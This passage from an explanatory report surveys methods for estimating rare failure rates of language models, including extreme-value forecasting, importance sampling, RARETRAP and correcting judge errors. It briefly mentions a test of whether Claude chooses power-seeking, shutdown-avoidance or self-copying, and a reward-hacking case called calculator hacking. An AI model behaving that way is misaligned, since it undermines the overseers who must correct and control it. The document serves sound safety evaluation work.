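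To test the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all long out of date. To save computation, the researchers mostly defined failure as producing one particular harmful sentence, because software can calculate its probability without generating any answers.

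For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which treats all the scores as a bell curve, so its forecast for the extreme prompts depends largely on the many ordinary ones. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of 10.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of any prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
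| Share of prompts above a chosen risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large but smaller than the log-normal model's 2.4, a factor of about 250. More test prompts reduced the error in the straight-line forecasts of the highest risk, from a factor of about 100 with 100 prompts to about 20 with 1,000. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

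The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The straight-line method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal model 72% of the time. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

The third row of the table concerns the chance that at least one of n answers is a failure,

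1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the risks of the individual prompts. This can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If 500,000 prompts each have a risk of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%.

A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku resembled real misuse more closely. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and counted any that contained a key term for the substance. The forecasts of the highest risk were off by 17 percentage points on average, or a factor of about 1.5. The factor is small partly because the highest risks were large, and no risk can exceed 100%.

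In another test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts. The method's forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal model. The advantage was smaller, 14 points against 18, when no system prompt in the test had pushed the chance above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

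### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Estimating each prompt's risk is expensive if the evaluator has to wait for failures to happen by chance. Angell and colleagues instead sample answers from a variant of the model that fails more often, then correct for the difference. The correction gives each harmful answer the weight

probability of the answer from the original model ÷ probability of the answer from the variant.

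Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the variant gives it 20% of the time. Each harmful answer from the variant then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the variant, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 answers from the original model, the evaluator would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

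This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues checked it against counts of harmful answers among 10,000 per request, and left out requests that produced none. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 answers will include none, so the check provides little evidence about rarer failures.

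In the direct counts, the share of requests with a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74.0% as the number of answers per request grew. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 answers per request, so which model is safer depends on how many times an attacker can ask.

Because these estimates take less computation, the researchers could also study how wording affects risk. They had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none meant to trick the models under test. For one request, Llama's estimated risk rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most dangerous rewording. The first figure is too small to check by counting, but the second is easy to confirm. A low risk for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will refuse the same request in other words.

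To allow for this, Angell and colleagues treated all the rewordings as one population and used 30% of them to predict the worst risk among the rest. If a share F of prompts have a risk below some threshold, the chance that n new prompts include at least one above it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99.9% and n = 1,000, this chance is about 63%. The predictions were close to the observed results.

### When reweighting goes wrong

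Importance sampling depends on the variant producing every kind of failure that the original model produces. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, for a total risk of 1 in 10,000. The variant gives the first kind 20% of the time but the second only once in a million answers. A sample of 500 answers will almost always contain only the first kind, so the estimate will be about half the true risk. About one sample in 2,000 will include the second kind, which has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to around 10%. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low.

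*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes two limitations of Angell and colleagues' method. The method needs examples of the failure to start with, which may be hard to find when the failure is very rare. It also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial models seldom have.

An independent comparison gave less favourable results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three categories of harmful request, using a Llama model and 1,024 answers per estimate. The average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. However, in two of the three categories the variant gave harmful answers less often than the original model (1.9% against 3.8% in one case), which suggests it was not working as intended. Harmful answers were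 also common enough (0.25% to 3.8%) that counting them directly would have been reasonable.

Liu and colleagues propose a method that uses only the original model. It generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to compare them. It copies unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' weights to keep the total probability the same. The evidence for the method comes from its inventors' own tests, where its errors in the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%.

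### Choosing riskier prompts

Evaluators can apply the same correction to prompts. Williams and colleagues suggest using it to find rarer failures in deployment simulation, by including more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely and then giving each one less weight.

Pinterest already measures harmful content on its platform this way. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views and on a risk score from an automatic classifier. Pinterest adds a small constant to the score so that even items that look harmless have some chance of selection. The risk score isn't used to judge whether an item breaks the rules, so a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

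*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a program to learn which inputs a model is most likely to get wrong, then samples more of those. Models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy had estimated failure rates that differed by a factor of up to 2.4. On an ordinary test of 1,000 questions, each model would make less than one error on average.

### RARETRAP

Some failures come in degrees, and an evaluator can approach the worst ones in stages. RARETRAP, the method that Eshra and colleagues introduced in September 2026, does this using only a model's prompts and answers, so it also works on commercial models. The researchers tested it on two faults that waste computing power: extremely long answers and endless repetition. For long answers, it works as follows:

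1. Draw 1,000 prompts at random from a fixed distribution and record the length of each answer.
2. Find the length that the longest 10% of the answers reach.
3. Make small random changes to the prompts behind those answers. Keep a changed prompt only if its answer is still at least that long, and continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least 10% of the answers reach the target length.
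5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the target was 20,000 tokens. The first three stages reached lengths of 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the answers in the last set reached the target. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335,

or about 1 in 3,000. The method used 3,700 answers. The same number of answers to randomly drawn prompts would be expected to include only about one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate. RARETRAP also leaves the evaluator with a collection of prompts that cause the fault, which developers can use to correct it.

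These probabilities are not failure rates in real use, because a program assembles each prompt from random numbers and the vocabulary of a small open model. Across all the tests, changing the vocabulary moved the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model from Nvidia, the estimated probability of an extremely long answer was 54.5% with the model's own vocabulary and 0.93% with that of Qwen3-0.6B. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

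Using the same prompt distribution for every model makes comparisons fairer. With the Qwen3-0.6B vocabulary, the probability of an extremely long answer among the ten open models ranged from 0.13% for Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. But models can still differ for reasons unrelated to the fault. GPT-5.4's probability was 1.3%, about 39 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the provider's safety filter had blocked 73% of the original prompts sent to Claude. If blocked prompts can never lead to a long answer, Claude's rate on the remaining prompts was about 0.12%, which reduces the ratio to about 11.

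In four cases, Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five RARETRAP runs with direct counting, and the results agreed within the margin of error. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The method also needs a measure that rises gradually towards the failure. Length is one such measure, but as Yang and colleagues point out, some outcomes are yes or no, such as whether an agent deleted important data. An outcome like this doesn't show whether one harmless run came closer to failure than another.

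### Defining the failure and detecting it

All of these methods require the evaluator to name the failure in advance, so none could have estimated the rate of calculator hacking before someone noticed it.

Changing the definition of failure later can also invalidate the results. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model, counting toxic content as failure. The method of Angell and colleagues was off by 3% under the original definition. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same stories, the error grew to 58%, because the variant had focused on the most toxic stories and produced too few milder ones. Four versions of their own method were off by between 1% and 14% on the broader definition. Text from the original model is easier to reuse when the definition changes.

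The judge can cause even larger errors, because false alarms make up a larger share of what it flags as failures get rarer. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true failure rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, so about half of the items it flags are mistakes. If the true rate were one in a million, the same judge would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure.

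If the judge's error rates are known, the evaluator can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with a confidence interval. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers and flags 0.19% of all answers. The corrected failure rate is 0.10%, but it would be about 0.04% if the false-alarm rate were 0.15%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 100,000 harmless answers with reliable labels, and estimating a failure rate of one in a million would require far greater precision.

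A judge that misses failures creates the opposite problem, and the correction cannot help if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges of AI agents that handle transactions, argues that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without separate human labels. If human labels showed that a judge catches one failure in five, zero flags in 1,000 answers would allow a true rate of up to about 1.5%, five times the limit for a perfect judge.

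### Estimates that nobody can check

The rarest probabilities are the hardest to verify, because a direct count would need millions or billions of answers. Researchers can check their methods on artificial events with known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) did this in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using very small models and events as rare as one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate, and it did best when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates. The researchers' own method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. They conclude that a method that errs on the high side may suit someone checking for catastrophic risks but may not suit someone who has to investigate every alarm.

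Extrapolation also depends on the pattern among the riskiest test prompts continuing beyond them. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel pattern with an analogy to how language models improve during training, not with a proof. Their forecasts covered at most about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would cover six. They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt to the model.

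A version of model B might always fail on the one prompt in 100,000 that contains a rare phrase, and have small, smoothly varying risks on all the others. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the phrase. The ten highest risks in the test could then lie on a perfectly straight line and give a very low forecast for a million prompts, even though about ten of those prompts would fail every time.
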